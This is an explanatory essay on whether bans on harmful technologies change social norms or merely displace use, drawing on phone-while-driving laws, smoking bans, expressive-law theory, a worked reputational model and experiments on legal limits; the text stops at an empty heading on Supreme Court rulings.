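# Whether Banning a Harmful Technology Changes Norms or Only Shifts Its Use

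## What a ban can change, and how the change is measured

A ban, or prohibition, is a legal rule that forbids people to make, sell, possess or use something. It differs from a tax, which raises the price of something but keeps it legal, and from a licence, which keeps it legal for people who qualify. Governments have banned indoor smoking, smacking children, guns, large sailing ships and bathtubs. Lawmakers who ban something harmful often want people both to stop using or doing it and to come to think it wrong. Either can happen without the other, so after any ban it makes sense to ask whether use has fallen, moved to another product or place, or become hidden, and to ask separately whether people now disapprove of it.

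Phone use while driving is a convenient example because it is common and researchers have measured it in many ways. Many American states now forbid drivers to hold a phone but typically still allow hands-free calls.

### Norms, perceptions and attitudes

The word "norm" can mean what most people do (the descriptive norm) or what most people approve or disapprove of (the injunctive norm). *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated the two and showed that they can conflict. In a hospital car park, the researchers tucked handbills under the windscreen wipers of visitors' cars, after either cleaning the floor or scattering litter on it. Disapproval of littering is widespread and presumably did not vary with the state of the floor, yet 41% of visitors dropped the handbill in the dirty car park and 11% in the clean one. The gap widened to 54% against 6%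 when visitors had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor.

Researchers can measure the descriptive norm among drivers with roadside counts or surveys. In 2024, observers saw 1.9% of drivers at intersections talking on a handheld phone at any given moment, according to *Distracted driving*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. In Zhang and Steinbach's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026), a survey of about 2,700 licensed American drivers, 32% said they had talked on a handheld phone while driving in the past 30 days, and 28% said they had typed a message. These figures are compatible with the roadside count because they cover a month of driving rather than a single moment.

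A perceived norm is what a person believes, rightly or wrongly, that others do or approve of. In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected the people important to them to disapprove of texting while driving, and 88% thought drivers in their neighbourhood used phones at least sometimes. A private attitude is what a driver thinks is right or wrong, regardless of what others think. The survey approximated this with a question about danger, which is not quite the same as wrongness, and 93% rated texting as very or extremely dangerous.

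Perceptions of how common a behaviour is should be measured separately because, according to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, they guide behaviour but rarely match actual rates. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who thought risky driving was common in their area were more likely to report doing it themselves. That perception could encourage risky driving, or driving that way could lead people to believe that others do too.

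A law could change any one of these without changing the others. Disapproval of texting while driving is already about as high as surveys ever record, which leaves little room for moral persuasion to increase it, yet more than a quarter of drivers text anyway.

### Two claims about what bans achieve

One school holds that laws can shape people's views of right and wrong. In *Law, Moral Attitudes, and Behavioral Change*, Bilz and Nadler (2014) explain that this is attractive because the state has far less need to watch and punish people if a law changes what they think is right. Their example of success is American sexual harassment law. In 2012 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled against a dental hygienist whose boss had fired her because he found her attractive and his wife was jealous. The ruling followed settled law, but the press ridiculed it, including the right-leaning *Chicago Tribune*. Bilz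 and Nadler take this reaction as a sign that three decades of harassment law had raised people's expectations of workplace conduct beyond what the law required.

Some governments intend their bans to change attitudes. Two years before Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, its government said it wanted Scots to reject smoking as "outdated and unfashionable" (quoted in *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*). If a law can change attitudes through what it says, apart from its penalties (an expressive effect, explained in the next section), then after a ban there is much less need to persuade people one at a time.

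The opposing claim is that a ban passed before the public agrees with it only shifts use elsewhere. People who see nothing wrong with the technology will still want it, and someone will supply it in another form, in another place or in secret. Bilz and Nadler themselves describe a case in which changes in the law failed to change attitudes. American gun laws have tightened and loosened over a century, while support for limited controls such as registration has stayed at around three quarters of the public. They suggest that guns, unlike cigarettes, are part of a cultural group's identity, and that its members see gun laws as an attack on their way of life.

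### Kelly's thousand years of bans

Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, popularised the sceptical claim in *The Futility of Prohibition*. He looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the last thousand years, which he defined as an official injunction against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group, and found about 40. He plotted how long each had lasted against the year it began. A few lasted a century or more, including those on guns in Japan under the shoguns (one century), silk reeling in Italy (two) and exploration ships in Ming China (three). Later bans were shorter, and Kelly concluded that a ban lasts little longer than a technology ordinarily does before something newer replaces it. He regards bans as postponements because what one country forbids will thrive in another.

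The slope of Kelly's chart is weaker evidence than it seems that bans have become shorter, because he plotted only bans that had already ended. A ban that began 400 years before he wrote could appear with any length up to 400 years, while one that began 30 years before could appear only with a length of 30 years or less. Recent bans would therefore seem shorter even if the lifespan of bans had never changed.

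Kelly's definition of failure also favours his thesis. He counts a ban as failed if it ends or if the technology survives anywhere in the world. But a country may lift a ban because its people no longer believe the technology is harmful (his list of banned inventions includes vaccines and electricity), and that isn't evidence that anyone evaded the ban while it was in force. Some of his cases had little to do with harm. France banned machine-made cotton cloth to protect household weavers, and Kelly grants that such economic bans can reach their goals in the short term. He acknowledges that whether bans work while in force is a much harder question. His figures for how long bans lasted don't measure that or what anyone thought.

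AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers counterexamples, arguing that bans or crushing regulation have sometimes halted one industry while the rest of society moved on. It suggests that someone in 1978 would have been surprised to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. The example is imperfect because utilities did finish reactors they had already begun, and heavy regulation is not strictly a ban. Still, Kelly would have to call 45 years of near-standstill a postponement, even though opponents of nuclear power would say they got most of what they had asked for.

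### Four combinations

A ban can change norms, meaning what people think about a technology, and it can also shift how people use it. The same ban may do both, change only norms, shift only use, or do neither.

| | Use falls | Use moves or hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm changes** | Sexual harassment at work | Texting with the phone out of sight |
| **Norm stays as it was** | Smoking, as daily smokers see it | Handheld calls that become hands-free calls |

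Sexual harassment belongs in the top left because, on Bilz and Nadler's account, the law pushed it to the margins without eliminating it. Indoor smoking bans nearly belong there. According to *Has Childhood Smoking Reduced Following Smoke-Free Public Places Legislation?*, support for such laws rose after they took effect, people became less accepting of smoking near others, and bar workers' breathing improved. Whether use fell depends on whether one counts only smoking in pubs, which the law banned, or all smoking, including where it remained legal.

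Use can also fall while the norm stays the same. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* covers daily smokers in four countries where tobacco rules tightened and smoking declined, but the smokers' own norms did not shift against smoking. Part of the reason may be that some smokers who came to disapprove of smoking quit, and so dropped out of the sample. The share of British youth who thought smoking acceptable fell over a similar period, so the norm may differ between groups.

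People disapprove of texting while driving, and some drivers still do it covertly, but nobody has established that the bans caused the disapproval. Turnbull, Khanal and Dakin (2021), in *The effect of cellphone position on driving and gaze behaviour*, describe drivers who hold the phone in their laps so that police cannot see it. They cite an earlier estimate that about 80% of drivers use phones covertly. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 38% of Americans who admit to reading a message at the wheel in a given month, and it may apply only to the people the earlier researchers asked.

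*Talking on handsfree and handheld cellphones while driving* (Benedetti, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared American states with and without handheld bans, using 16,067 survey responses from 2012 to 2017. In states with bans, 34% of drivers reported handheld calls, against 56% elsewhere, but 57% reported hands-free calls, against 48%. Fewer drivers in those states talked on any phone at all (64% against 73%). Use had therefore both fallen and shifted, and most real bans probably have a similar mixed effect. The important measure in such cases is the displacement share, the rise in substitute use divided by the fall in banned use, which is covered in "Where banned use goes".

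Drivers appear to have little objection to hands-free phone use, the substitute for handheld use. Only 20% in Zhang and Steinbach's survey thought it very or extremely dangerous, and 61% had done it in the past month. If hands-free calls distract as much as handheld ones, as Turnbull and colleagues believe, American drivers have learnt to condemn holding a phone but not being distracted by a call.

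### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

*Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation* reports that 24% of people in England smoked in 2007, when the ban on smoking in enclosed public places began, and 14% in 2018. The ban may not explain all of this ten-point fall, because British governments were also raising tobacco taxes, banning tobacco advertising and paying for help with quitting.

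*Impact of Scottish Smoke-Free Legislation on Smoking Quit Attempts and Prevalence* provides a more detailed record. Prescriptions for nicotine replacement, a sign of attempts to quit, jumped about three months before the ban took effect, and smoking fell by 1.7 percentage points. Within a year of the ban, prescriptions had returned to their old level and smoking to its underlying trend. The approaching ban probably led smokers who already planned to quit to do so sooner, leaving fewer to quit afterwards. Using the last month before the ban as a baseline would therefore miss the start of the effect, while comparing two dates ten years apart would credit the ban with changes that the trend would have produced anyway.

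The usual remedy is to find a similar place where the law did not change, and to subtract its change from the change in the place with the ban:

(Arizona after − Arizona before) − (Nevada after − Nevada before)

Subtracting the change in a place without a ban from the change in a place with one gives the ban's effect, provided that the two places would otherwise have changed in parallel. IIHS's *Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) made this comparison for a law that Arizona passed in 2019. Data from insurers' safe-driving apps showed that by 2024 drivers were spending 26% less of their time on handheld calls. Typing and scrolling, which the law also forbade, did not decline. Roadside observers saw calls drop by only about 7%, which could have been due to chance.

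Even here, other causes could explain some of the results. Nevada had already banned texting and handheld calls in 2012. The Arizona law took effect during the pandemic, when police enforcement fell nationwide, and the state police cut their citations by a third between 2021 and 2024. But observers saw handheld calls decline in Phoenix, which had no handheld ban before the state law, and not in Tucson, where the city had already banned most of what the state law prohibited. This difference suggests that the law did reduce handheld calls.

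People also hide what the law forbids, which makes a ban's effect harder to measure. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) matched app data to police reports for nearly 17,000 crashes. The apps recorded phone use in the last 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police noted it in under 1%. Officers often cannot see what a driver was doing, and drivers are reluctant to tell them.

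A constant undercount would do little harm to a comparison over time, but a ban gives people a new reason to lie. If 40 in 100 drivers text both before and after a ban, and the ban leads 10 of those 40 to deny it, a survey will show texting down by a quarter even though it has not changed. The comparison by Benedetti and colleagues may have this problem, since some drivers in ban states may hold the phone but report using it hands-free. Survey questions can also be too broad to show whether people have switched to another form of use. *Cellphone laws and teens’ calling while driving* relied on a survey that did not separate handheld from hands-free calls, so a teenager who switched from one to the other appeared unaffected by the law.

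Counting injury crashes avoids some of the problem of drivers misreporting their phone use, because these crashes usually leave a record whether or not the driver is honest. Safe Home Alabama (2022), a road-safety news site, reports an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that used Colorado and Idaho as comparison states. Rear-end injury crashes fell by 11% in Washington and 9% in Oregon after those two states banned drivers from holding a phone. IIHS found no such reduction in California, whose law was looser.

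A ban's effect on attitudes is harder to isolate than its effect on use, because laws and norms tend to change together. A parliament is most likely to ban a practice when voters have already begun to turn against it, and their opinion may keep shifting for the same reasons. In 1979 Sweden, the standard case, became the first country to forbid all corporal punishment of children, partly to change public attitudes (Durrant 1999, *Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban*). Most Swedish parents now view smacking very negatively. But Swedish lawmakers had been narrowing the parental right to punish since 1957, when they removed a Penal Code exception that protected parents from prosecution. *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment* (Roberts 2000) examined whether the law had changed opinion, and *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (2013) lists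 Roberts among several scholars who suspect that a general change in values caused much of the shift. It adds that the ban's benefits were still in dispute thirty years on.

Polls taken before and after a law passes give limited evidence of whether it changed attitudes. Bilz and Nadler cite one such comparison, for a proposed gun law in Virginia, in which public attitudes were the same six months after the legislature voted as before. But different pollsters ran the two polls, and six months is a short time for a law to change attitudes.

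## How a law can alter what people approve of

Economists who study law usually treat a penalty as a price. A fine makes the banned act more expensive, so people do less of it. Legal scholars including Lawrence Lessig, in *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), and Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), argue that laws also affect behaviour through what they express, whatever the penalty. Scholars have proposed several explanations for this effect. People might learn from a law that something is harmful, or that others disapprove of it. They might follow the rule because each expects the rest to follow it. Or they might draw new conclusions about the character of anyone who keeps doing what the law bans.

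Of these routes, only learning about harm is likely to change private attitudes directly. The others can work even when people's private attitudes stay the same.

### Learning about harm and about approval

In *The Expressive Powers of Law*, the American law professor Richard McAdams sorts the kinds of information a law can carry. Some laws convey facts about the physical world, such as whether anti-lock brakes are worth having. Rasmusen (2015), reviewing the book in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, gives the example of the American rule that drug companies must prove a medicine safe and effective before selling it. The rule coerces the companies, but patients and doctors mainly benefit from knowing that any medicine on sale has passed a demanding test. Rasmusen thinks regulators could achieve much of the same effect by letting companies sell everything and only putting a seal on the medicines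 that passed.

Someone who learns from a ban that a product is dangerous may well come to think that using it around other people is wrong. But people can also draw conclusions from what a ban leaves out. Drivers could infer from a ban on handheld calls alone, for example, that the danger lies in holding the phone, which may be part of why so few of them worry about hands-free calls.

A law can also be evidence of what other people think. Citizens who see a ban pass can infer that many others wanted it. Rasmusen gives two reasons why this might change their own views. For people who have never thought much about an issue, majority opinion is a sensible guide to the truth. And some people like to be on the side of the majority, or of whoever is winning.

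A law is evidence only that somebody with enough power wanted it. That could be most voters or a small group with strong feelings and good lobbyists, and citizens often can't tell which. Rasmusen adds that a government has limited credibility and loses some whenever people catch it in a false claim. People may also already know what others disapprove of. American drivers, for example, expect disapproval if they text at the wheel, so they would learn little from another texting ban.

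### A rule to coordinate on

*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) describes how a law can change behavior by changing what people expect others to do, without telling anyone what is good or bad. For example, in a country where drivers have no custom about which side of the road to use, the government might announce that they should drive on the right, without threatening punishment. Each driver would then expect the others to keep right, and so would want to keep right too. The announcement makes one of two equally good solutions stand out, which game theorists call making it a focal point.

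In most disputes over a harmful product, by contrast, people disagree about the outcome they want. McAdams argues that the theory still applies if there is an outcome everyone wants to avoid. A smoker and a non-smoker in a waiting room want different things, but both may want to avoid a quarrel. If custom favours smokers, the non-smoker keeps quiet. After a ban, both may expect the smoker to give way, even if an inspector is unlikely to visit. Smoking bans are one of the two applications McAdams works through.

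Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, explains how a shift in expectations could create a lasting norm. His argument depends on the fact that standing up for a rule is risky when few others do. Criticising a smoker in a building full of smokers invites confrontation, while in a building with one smoker it is easy. A community can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one in which nearly everyone smokes indoors and one in which nearly nobody does. In one of Cooter's illustrations the dividing line is at 75%: if more than three quarters of people do the right thing, the rest follow, and if fewer do, the norm unravels. A law can carry people over the line without enforcement if enough of them obey it out of respect for the law. Cooter suggests that smoking bans in American airports and laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs worked in this way. (The section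 "Why people ignore bans that their peers ignore" examines where such lines fall.)

Some norms have only one stable state. For example, as dishonest sellers multiply, wary buyers may stick with honest ones, leaving more cheats to compete for fewer customers. Cheating then settles at an intermediate level. Cooter concludes that an unenforced law would achieve little in such cases, except by prompting law-abiding people to put more effort into punishing cheats themselves.

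On this account, a law can change what a community does and demands without changing what any individual values. Cooter believes that laws can sometimes change individual values too. People may internalise an obligation, so that they feel bad about breaking it, when having such a conscience benefits them, for example by making them more productive business partners. But in *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?*, he argues that a state can express values and deter people more easily than it can make them internalise anything. In *Expressive Law*, Bohnet and Cooter go further and propose that the law has its largest effects through coordination, since penalties change behaviour only at the margin and people's preferences are fairly stable.

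Frederick Schauer, whose book *The Force of Law* Rasmusen reviews alongside McAdams's, doubts that governments deserve much credit for coordination. He argues that drivers would have settled on one side of the road anyway, and that trade associations can set standards. McAdams concedes that private people can create focal points too, but replies that a law can bring people to a convention faster and can upset an existing one. The power to upset a convention matters more for bans, because they typically arrive when using the product is already a well-established custom.

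However, a norm that rests only on expectations is fragile. Rasmusen notes that, on the coordination theory, citizens obey a government only as long as they see others obeying. The same should be true of a ban. But he also explains how such a norm could outlast its penalties. A government may force people into a pattern of behaviour, then drop the punishment once everyone expects the pattern to continue.

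### What abstaining reveals about a person

Lessig's best-known example is duelling. A man who refused a challenge looked like a coward, so men who disliked duelling fought anyway. Once the law forbade duels, a man could refuse by citing the law, and refusing no longer proved that he was afraid. *Can Laws Send the Right Message* (Roy, 2025) retells the story and notes that this was possible because duelling was already unpopular and people accepted obedience to the law as an excuse. Roy describes a similar change in South Korea, where lavish gifts to teachers and officials had been a mark of respect. Spending on gifts fell soon after a 2015 law set a limit of 50,000 won (about 45 dollars). People who had never enjoyed the expense could now give less without seeming stingy.

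Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. Each person decides whether to do something good for others at a cost to themselves. For a ban, the good act is abstaining from the banned product. In slightly simplified form, a person's utility is

utility = (v − c + y) × a + B + m × (what others believe v to be − the average v)

where

- a is 1 if the person abstains and 0 if they use the product;
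- v is how much the person cares about doing right, which others cannot see;
- c is the cost of going without the product;
- y is the penalty for using it, written here as an equal reward for abstaining;
- B is the benefit the person gets from everyone else's abstaining, which one person's choice doesn't affect;
- m is how much people care about their reputation.

Since nobody can observe v, people judge each other by what they do. They assume that an abstainer has the average v of all abstainers (call it H, for honour) and that a user has the average v of all users (S, for stigma, which is worse the lower S is). Abstaining therefore brings a person v − c + y + B + m × (H − average), and using brings B + m × (S − average). Subtracting one from the other shows that a person abstains if

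v − c + y + m × (H − S) ≥ 0

The left side is larger for people who care more, so everyone above some cutoff abstains and everyone below it uses. A person exactly at the cutoff, k, is indifferent:

k − c + y + m × (H − S) = 0

H and S themselves depend on k, because the cutoff determines who is in each group.

Suppose the government raises the penalty. The cutoff falls, and the people just below the old cutoff start abstaining. They care less than the existing abstainers, so average concern among abstainers drops and abstaining earns less respect. But they cared more than the remaining users, so average concern among users drops too, and using becomes more shameful. Social pressure to abstain rises if average concern falls further among users than among abstainers, and weakens if it falls less.

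Bénabou and Tirole show that if most people's values cluster around a middle level, social pressure is strongest when almost everyone or almost no one does the good act. The few people who mistreat their spouses look very bad because almost everyone else complies, while the few who give a kidney to a stranger look very good because almost no one does. Where both choices are common, neither reveals much about a person. Social pressure therefore amplifies the effect of penalties on behaviour that is already close to universal, and dampens it on behaviour that is rare and admired. They call the size of this amplification the social multiplier.

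### A worked example

As an invented example, let v range from 0 to 1 with density 2v, so that high values are more common than low ones. The share of people below the cutoff k is then k², the average v among users is 2k/3, and the gap H − S is (2/3)/(1 + k). If m is 0.6, the reputational motive is 0.4/(1 + k). Let the cost of going without, c, be 1, high enough that nobody would abstain if they did not care about their reputation.

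With no penalty, the cutoff solves

k − 1 + 0.4/(1 + k) = 0

Multiplying through by (1 + k) gives k² = 0.6, so k is about 0.775. The share of people who abstain is 1 − k², or 40%.

A penalty of 0.1 changes the equation to k² + 0.1k − 0.5 = 0, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.659 and raises abstention to 56.6%. The average v falls from 0.89 to 0.84 among abstainers, but it falls further among users, from 0.52 to 0.44. If the reputational motive had stayed at its old value, abstention would have reached only 54.5%. The extra stigma therefore accounts for about two points of the rise, and the penalty accounts for the rest.

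If the density is instead 2(1 − v), so that most people care little, the reputational motive becomes 0.4/(2 − k), which shrinks as the cutoff k falls.

| | Most people care a lot | Most people care little |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain with no penalty | 40% | 9.4% |
| Abstain with a penalty of 0.1 | 56.6% | 15.1% |
| Abstain with the penalty, if reputation had not changed | 54.5% | 16.5% |
| Reputational motive, before and after | 0.225, then 0.241 | 0.306, then 0.288 |

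In the second population, abstainers start as a small, admired minority. The penalty leads others to abstain partly to avoid it, which makes abstaining less impressive. The ban still reduces use, but by less than it would if nobody cared what others thought of the newcomers.

Bénabou and Tirole explicitly treat people's values as fixed, so nobody's v changes in either case. A survey of private attitudes in the first population would find no effect of the ban, even though users' neighbours now thought less of them.

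The model has some support from real behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole report work by Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) on local taxes in Britain. About 97% of people paid these taxes until 1990, when the government replaced a property tax with a very unpopular poll tax and evasion jumped to about 15%. The government abandoned the poll tax in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009. The model predicts this pattern if evaders look less disreputable once there are many of them. But evasion might also have stayed high because people had learnt how to evade the tax, or that little happened to those who did.

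### What people infer from the size of a penalty

So far everyone in the model knows how harmful the product is and how other people behave. Bénabou and Tirole then suppose that the government knows something citizens don't, and that citizens try to infer it from the penalty. They find that the government should set a harsher or milder penalty than it otherwise would, depending on what citizens are unsure about.

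A harsh penalty helps discourage use when citizens are unsure how much harm the product does. Punishing people has downsides, which a government has more reason to accept when the harm is large. Citizens therefore infer from a severe penalty that the harm is serious, and those who care about the consequences of their actions abstain for that reason as well as to avoid punishment.

If citizens are unsure how decently other people behave, a harsh penalty can do damage, because they may infer that many people would misbehave without it. A user then seems ordinary and has little to be ashamed of. From a mild penalty, citizens may infer that only disreputable people need deterring. They can believe this signal because, in the model, a government benefits more from weaker incentives when its citizens already behave well. This result applies to behaviour governed mainly by stigma, where most people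 comply. Both results depend on punishment being costly. A government that could punish for free would set whatever penalty produced the behaviour it wanted, and would have no reason to adjust it to influence what citizens believe about each other.

In practice, people may be unsure both how harmful an act is and how others behave. A heavy fine for texting at the wheel might persuade drivers that texting kills many people, or that everybody does it. Bénabou and Tirole consider one unknown at a time in this part of their analysis, so their model doesn't show which inference would be stronger. American drivers already rate texting as very dangerous, so a fine has more room to strengthen the less helpful belief that everybody does it. Experiments have found that sanctions can make people more pessimistic about each other, as the next section describes.

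People can also draw conclusions about one activity from how the law treats another. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that strict treatment of vandalism and fare-dodging may convince people that their community won't tolerate more serious crimes either. But heavy reliance on rewards and penalties may convince them that everyone is selfish, and so weaken habits such as helping strangers, which no government can police. The section "Whether a ban replaces moral argument" discusses whether laws weaken moral motives in practice.

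Citizens cannot learn some things from a penalty, including how closely people watch and judge each other. Every government would like its citizens to believe that their neighbours are vigilant, because that belief makes them behave better at no cost. A government would gain equally from suggesting this whether its population was watchful or indifferent, so citizens have no reason to believe it.

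Citizens also cannot fully infer public values from the law when abstaining is rare and admired. The government would then like people to think society is less public-spirited than it is, so that abstainers earn more honour. It would have to suggest this with weak incentives, but weak incentives benefit a government more when its citizens are public-spirited, so the signal fails. If that is right, a ban on something most people still use is a poor way to show what the public values or to get ahead of public opinion.

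A government could instead publish the facts about how people behave. But Bénabou and Tirole point out that it would prefer to publish good news and withhold bad news, and that sensible citizens would take its silence as a bad sign.

### People who don't know the law or don't identify with the state

Every route described so far requires people to know the law, but Roy, a legal researcher at the University of Hamburg, argues that they often don't. In a 2008 German study, fewer than half of the population had heard of a comprehensive two-year-old policy on workplace harassment. Those who have heard of a law often guess its contents from how people around them behave. British employees who said they knew the law on sexual harassment filled in the details from their own workplaces. Indian women who saw more violence in their homes and communities were less likely to think that the law punished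 it. In such cases the norm determines what people believe about the law, which is the reverse of what the expressive theories require.

This evidence counts against Bilz and Nadler's strong claim about American harassment law, at least as a general account of what such laws do. It counts less against similar claims about simple rules for public behaviour. Harassment and domestic violence laws are complicated, and the conduct they cover mostly happens out of sight, whereas anyone who walks into a pub after a smoking ban quickly finds out about it. People can also observe what their neighbours do more easily than what their neighbours approve of. American students, for instance, tend to overestimate how much their peers approve of drinking. A law might correct such a mistake even among people who know little else about the law.

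Roy also objects that people care about the opinion of particular groups, not of the nation as a whole. An employee looks to colleagues, and a parent to relatives or a religious community. A national law is weak evidence of what any such group thinks, and may be evidence that outsiders disapprove of the group. Roy cites some American states where news reports prompted by gun laws coincided with higher gun sales. Buyers may have been reacting against the laws, but they may also have been stocking up in case guns became harder to get.

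People who do not share a law's aims might still obey it if they believed that laws in general deserve obedience. Lessig's reluctant duellists relied on others believing this. But Roy cites surveys from places including Ghana, El Salvador and poor neighbourhoods of Philadelphia, in which many people felt no such duty. She uses this to explain why South Koreans quickly stopped giving expensive gifts while Indian families still pay dowries, the gifts from a bride's family to the groom's, six decades after India made them a crime. In both countries the custom burdened those who followed it, but South Koreans could expect others to respect the law. The comparison is suggestive, but refusing to pay a dowry may also put a daughter's marriage at risk, which is more serious than offending a teacher by not giving a gift.

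Roy does expect laws to change norms where no established custom exists, the rule is clear, and people generally expect compliance. The first French lockdown in 2020 met all three conditions. By the second set of restrictions, a few months later, people had formed their own ideas of acceptable behaviour during the pandemic, and more of them broke the rules. Most bans on popular products do not meet the first condition, because customs around using the product already exist when the ban begins.

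Roy argues that an ineffective law can do harm, because people who see one law widely ignored expect others to ignore the next. She cites a study of South American countries that strengthened their patent laws, in which foreign companies were quicker than local ones to file for patents. The researchers suspected that local companies had learnt from experience to wait until they saw whether the state would enforce a new law. Publicly shaming offenders has a similar drawback, since people who see a long list of names learn how common the offence is.

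## Experiments on laws, perceived norms and private beliefs

To find out whether a law changed a norm, researchers need cases that differ in legality and almost nothing else, such as driving just below and just above a speed limit. On a British motorway, 69 miles per hour is legal and 71 is not, although the two speeds are about equally dangerous. Without the law, people would presumably think about equally well of both drivers, so if they disapprove much more of the one driving at 71, the law is the likely cause.

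In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) used this reasoning in experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, and concluded that laws can influence norms. An earlier version (2021) gives detailed results for about 5,800 people in Britain and China.

### Disapproval on either side of a limit

Participants read short stories about people who were just inside or just outside a legal limit. In one story, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a local vandal who is either slightly over or slightly under 18. Each participant saw only one version of each story, and every story made clear that the person knew the limit and which side of it they were on. Participants rated the behaviour on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). A fall of 0.67 is one step on the scale, such as from "somewhat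 appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate".

The researchers wanted to measure perceived norms as well as people's own opinions, so they gave some participants a chance to win £30 by choosing the same rating as most other participants. In a separate version, one group gave their own opinions and a second group could win £30 by guessing the first group's most common answer.

To estimate the jump, Lane and colleagues fitted this equation to the ratings for each story:

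rating = a + b × distance + J × illegal + d × distance × illegal

Here "distance" is how far the behaviour is from the limit, and "illegal" is 1 outside the limit and 0 inside it. The terms with b and d let ratings change gradually on each side, and J is the sudden change at the limit. The table shows the raw drops between the two versions closest to the limit, from the smallest to the largest across the British samples. The Chinese limits differed from the British ones.

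| Story | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in Britain | Effect in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 | Weaker |
| Selling alcohol | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 | Weaker |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 | Strong |
| Drink-driving (blood alcohol) | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 | Not significant |
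| Speeding | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 | Strong |

In Britain, the two driving laws had the weakest effects. Among British students, the estimated jump for speeding was too small to distinguish from zero. Lane and colleagues explain this with a version of Bénabou and Tirole's theory, in which breaking a law lowers a person's standing because it shows they were willing to risk a penalty and a criminal record. A driver at 71 mph may have drifted over the limit by accident, and police may not be able to measure so small an excess, so observers learn less about the driver's character. British participants thought the driving offences were more likely to be accidental and harder to measure, and the jumps were generally smaller among those who thought so.

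A further experiment with 2,767 people supports the idea that observers judge character. Participants rated how likely the person in the story was to keep a promise, return excess change to a cashier or volunteer for a charity. When the person was just outside the legal limit on age of consent, alcohol or cash, ratings for returning the change fell by 0.54 to 0.68, and ratings for volunteering fell by 0.24 to 0.34. People evidently treat a small breach of the law as a sign of dishonesty more than of selfishness.

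The jumps might have occurred because participants who wanted to match each other's answers simply rated everything legal as appropriate, or because they assumed the government had evidence that harm changed sharply at exactly 18. Lane and colleagues therefore added invented limits with no legal force, such as one from a petition claiming that speeds up to 75 mph were appropriate and higher speeds were not. In seven of ten tests, ratings did not change significantly at the invented limit. The main exception was a stricter drink-driving limit backed by a panel of scientists, which produced about as large a drop in ratings as the legal limit. This happened with only one of the two payment methods, but it suggests that expert advice can sometimes mark out unacceptable behaviour as effectively as a law.

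Participants' own approval also fell at the legal limits, by similar amounts. But a customer aged 17 years and 11 months is hardly more vulnerable to alcohol than one aged 18 years and 1 month, so people can't have learnt from the law that selling to the younger one was more harmful. They disapproved of the sale because it was illegal, and that disapproval would probably disappear if Parliament abolished the limit.

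The method also misses any effect a law has on opinions of behaviour further from the limit. Lane and colleagues give the example of drivers who tolerate 74 mph when the limit is 70 but would condemn it if the limit were 65. Speed limits may therefore have more influence than the small jump in Britain suggests.

In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with about 4,000 people in Florida and Texas, and varied the race or gender of the people in the stories. They again found that laws generally had strong effects on norms. They had suspected that unequal policing might weaken the effect for some groups, since a conviction reveals less about someone the police may have treated unfairly. But the effect differed by race or gender in only one of 12 stories, where illegality increased disapproval of gun ownership more when the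 owner was black.

### Britain's first lockdown

Legal limits show how people judge long-standing laws. A new law could also change what people believe about each other, and the first British COVID-19 lockdown gave researchers an unusually good chance to test this. On 22 March 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson was still encouraging people to enjoy parks if they stayed two metres apart. The next evening he ordered them to stay at home except for a few purposes, banned gatherings of more than two people and closed non-essential shops.

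A large international survey happened to be under way, asking people whether others in their country should follow each of four measures and whether they believed their compatriots thought so. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) used over 99,000 responses from up to 58 countries, collected between 20 and 30 March. It subtracted the change in other countries from the change in Britain, as the Arizona study did with Nevada.

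Perceived support rose by about 14 points for a curfew, 13 for closing shops, 7 for avoiding gatherings and 3 for not shaking hands. Comparing only 22 March with 24 March gave similar results. People's own views on gatherings and handshakes did not change detectably, and their support for a curfew and closing shops rose only slightly.

Before the lockdown, Britons underestimated how much other people in the country supported most of the measures. Galbiati and colleagues conclude that the law mainly corrected this mistake, because people know that elected governments pay attention to what voters want. Consistent with this explanation, perceptions changed least for avoiding handshakes, the one measure whose support people had already estimated fairly accurately.

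Perceived support for a curfew rose by 14 points, but the gap between perceived and actual support narrowed by only about 4, so either personal views shifted more than the paper suggests or some people began to overestimate support. Perceived support may also have risen for reasons other than the law. People learned from the announcement that the epidemic was serious, and by the next day they could see that the streets were emptier. But if fear of the virus had been the main cause, people's own support should have risen more than it did.

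Behaviour changed as well. Time spent in parks fell by 29 percentage points, although police usually explained the rules instead of issuing fines. They issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, while French police issued more than a million. The survey responses cannot be matched to people's movements, so nobody knows how much of this change came from the change in perceived norms.

### Two Supreme Court rulings

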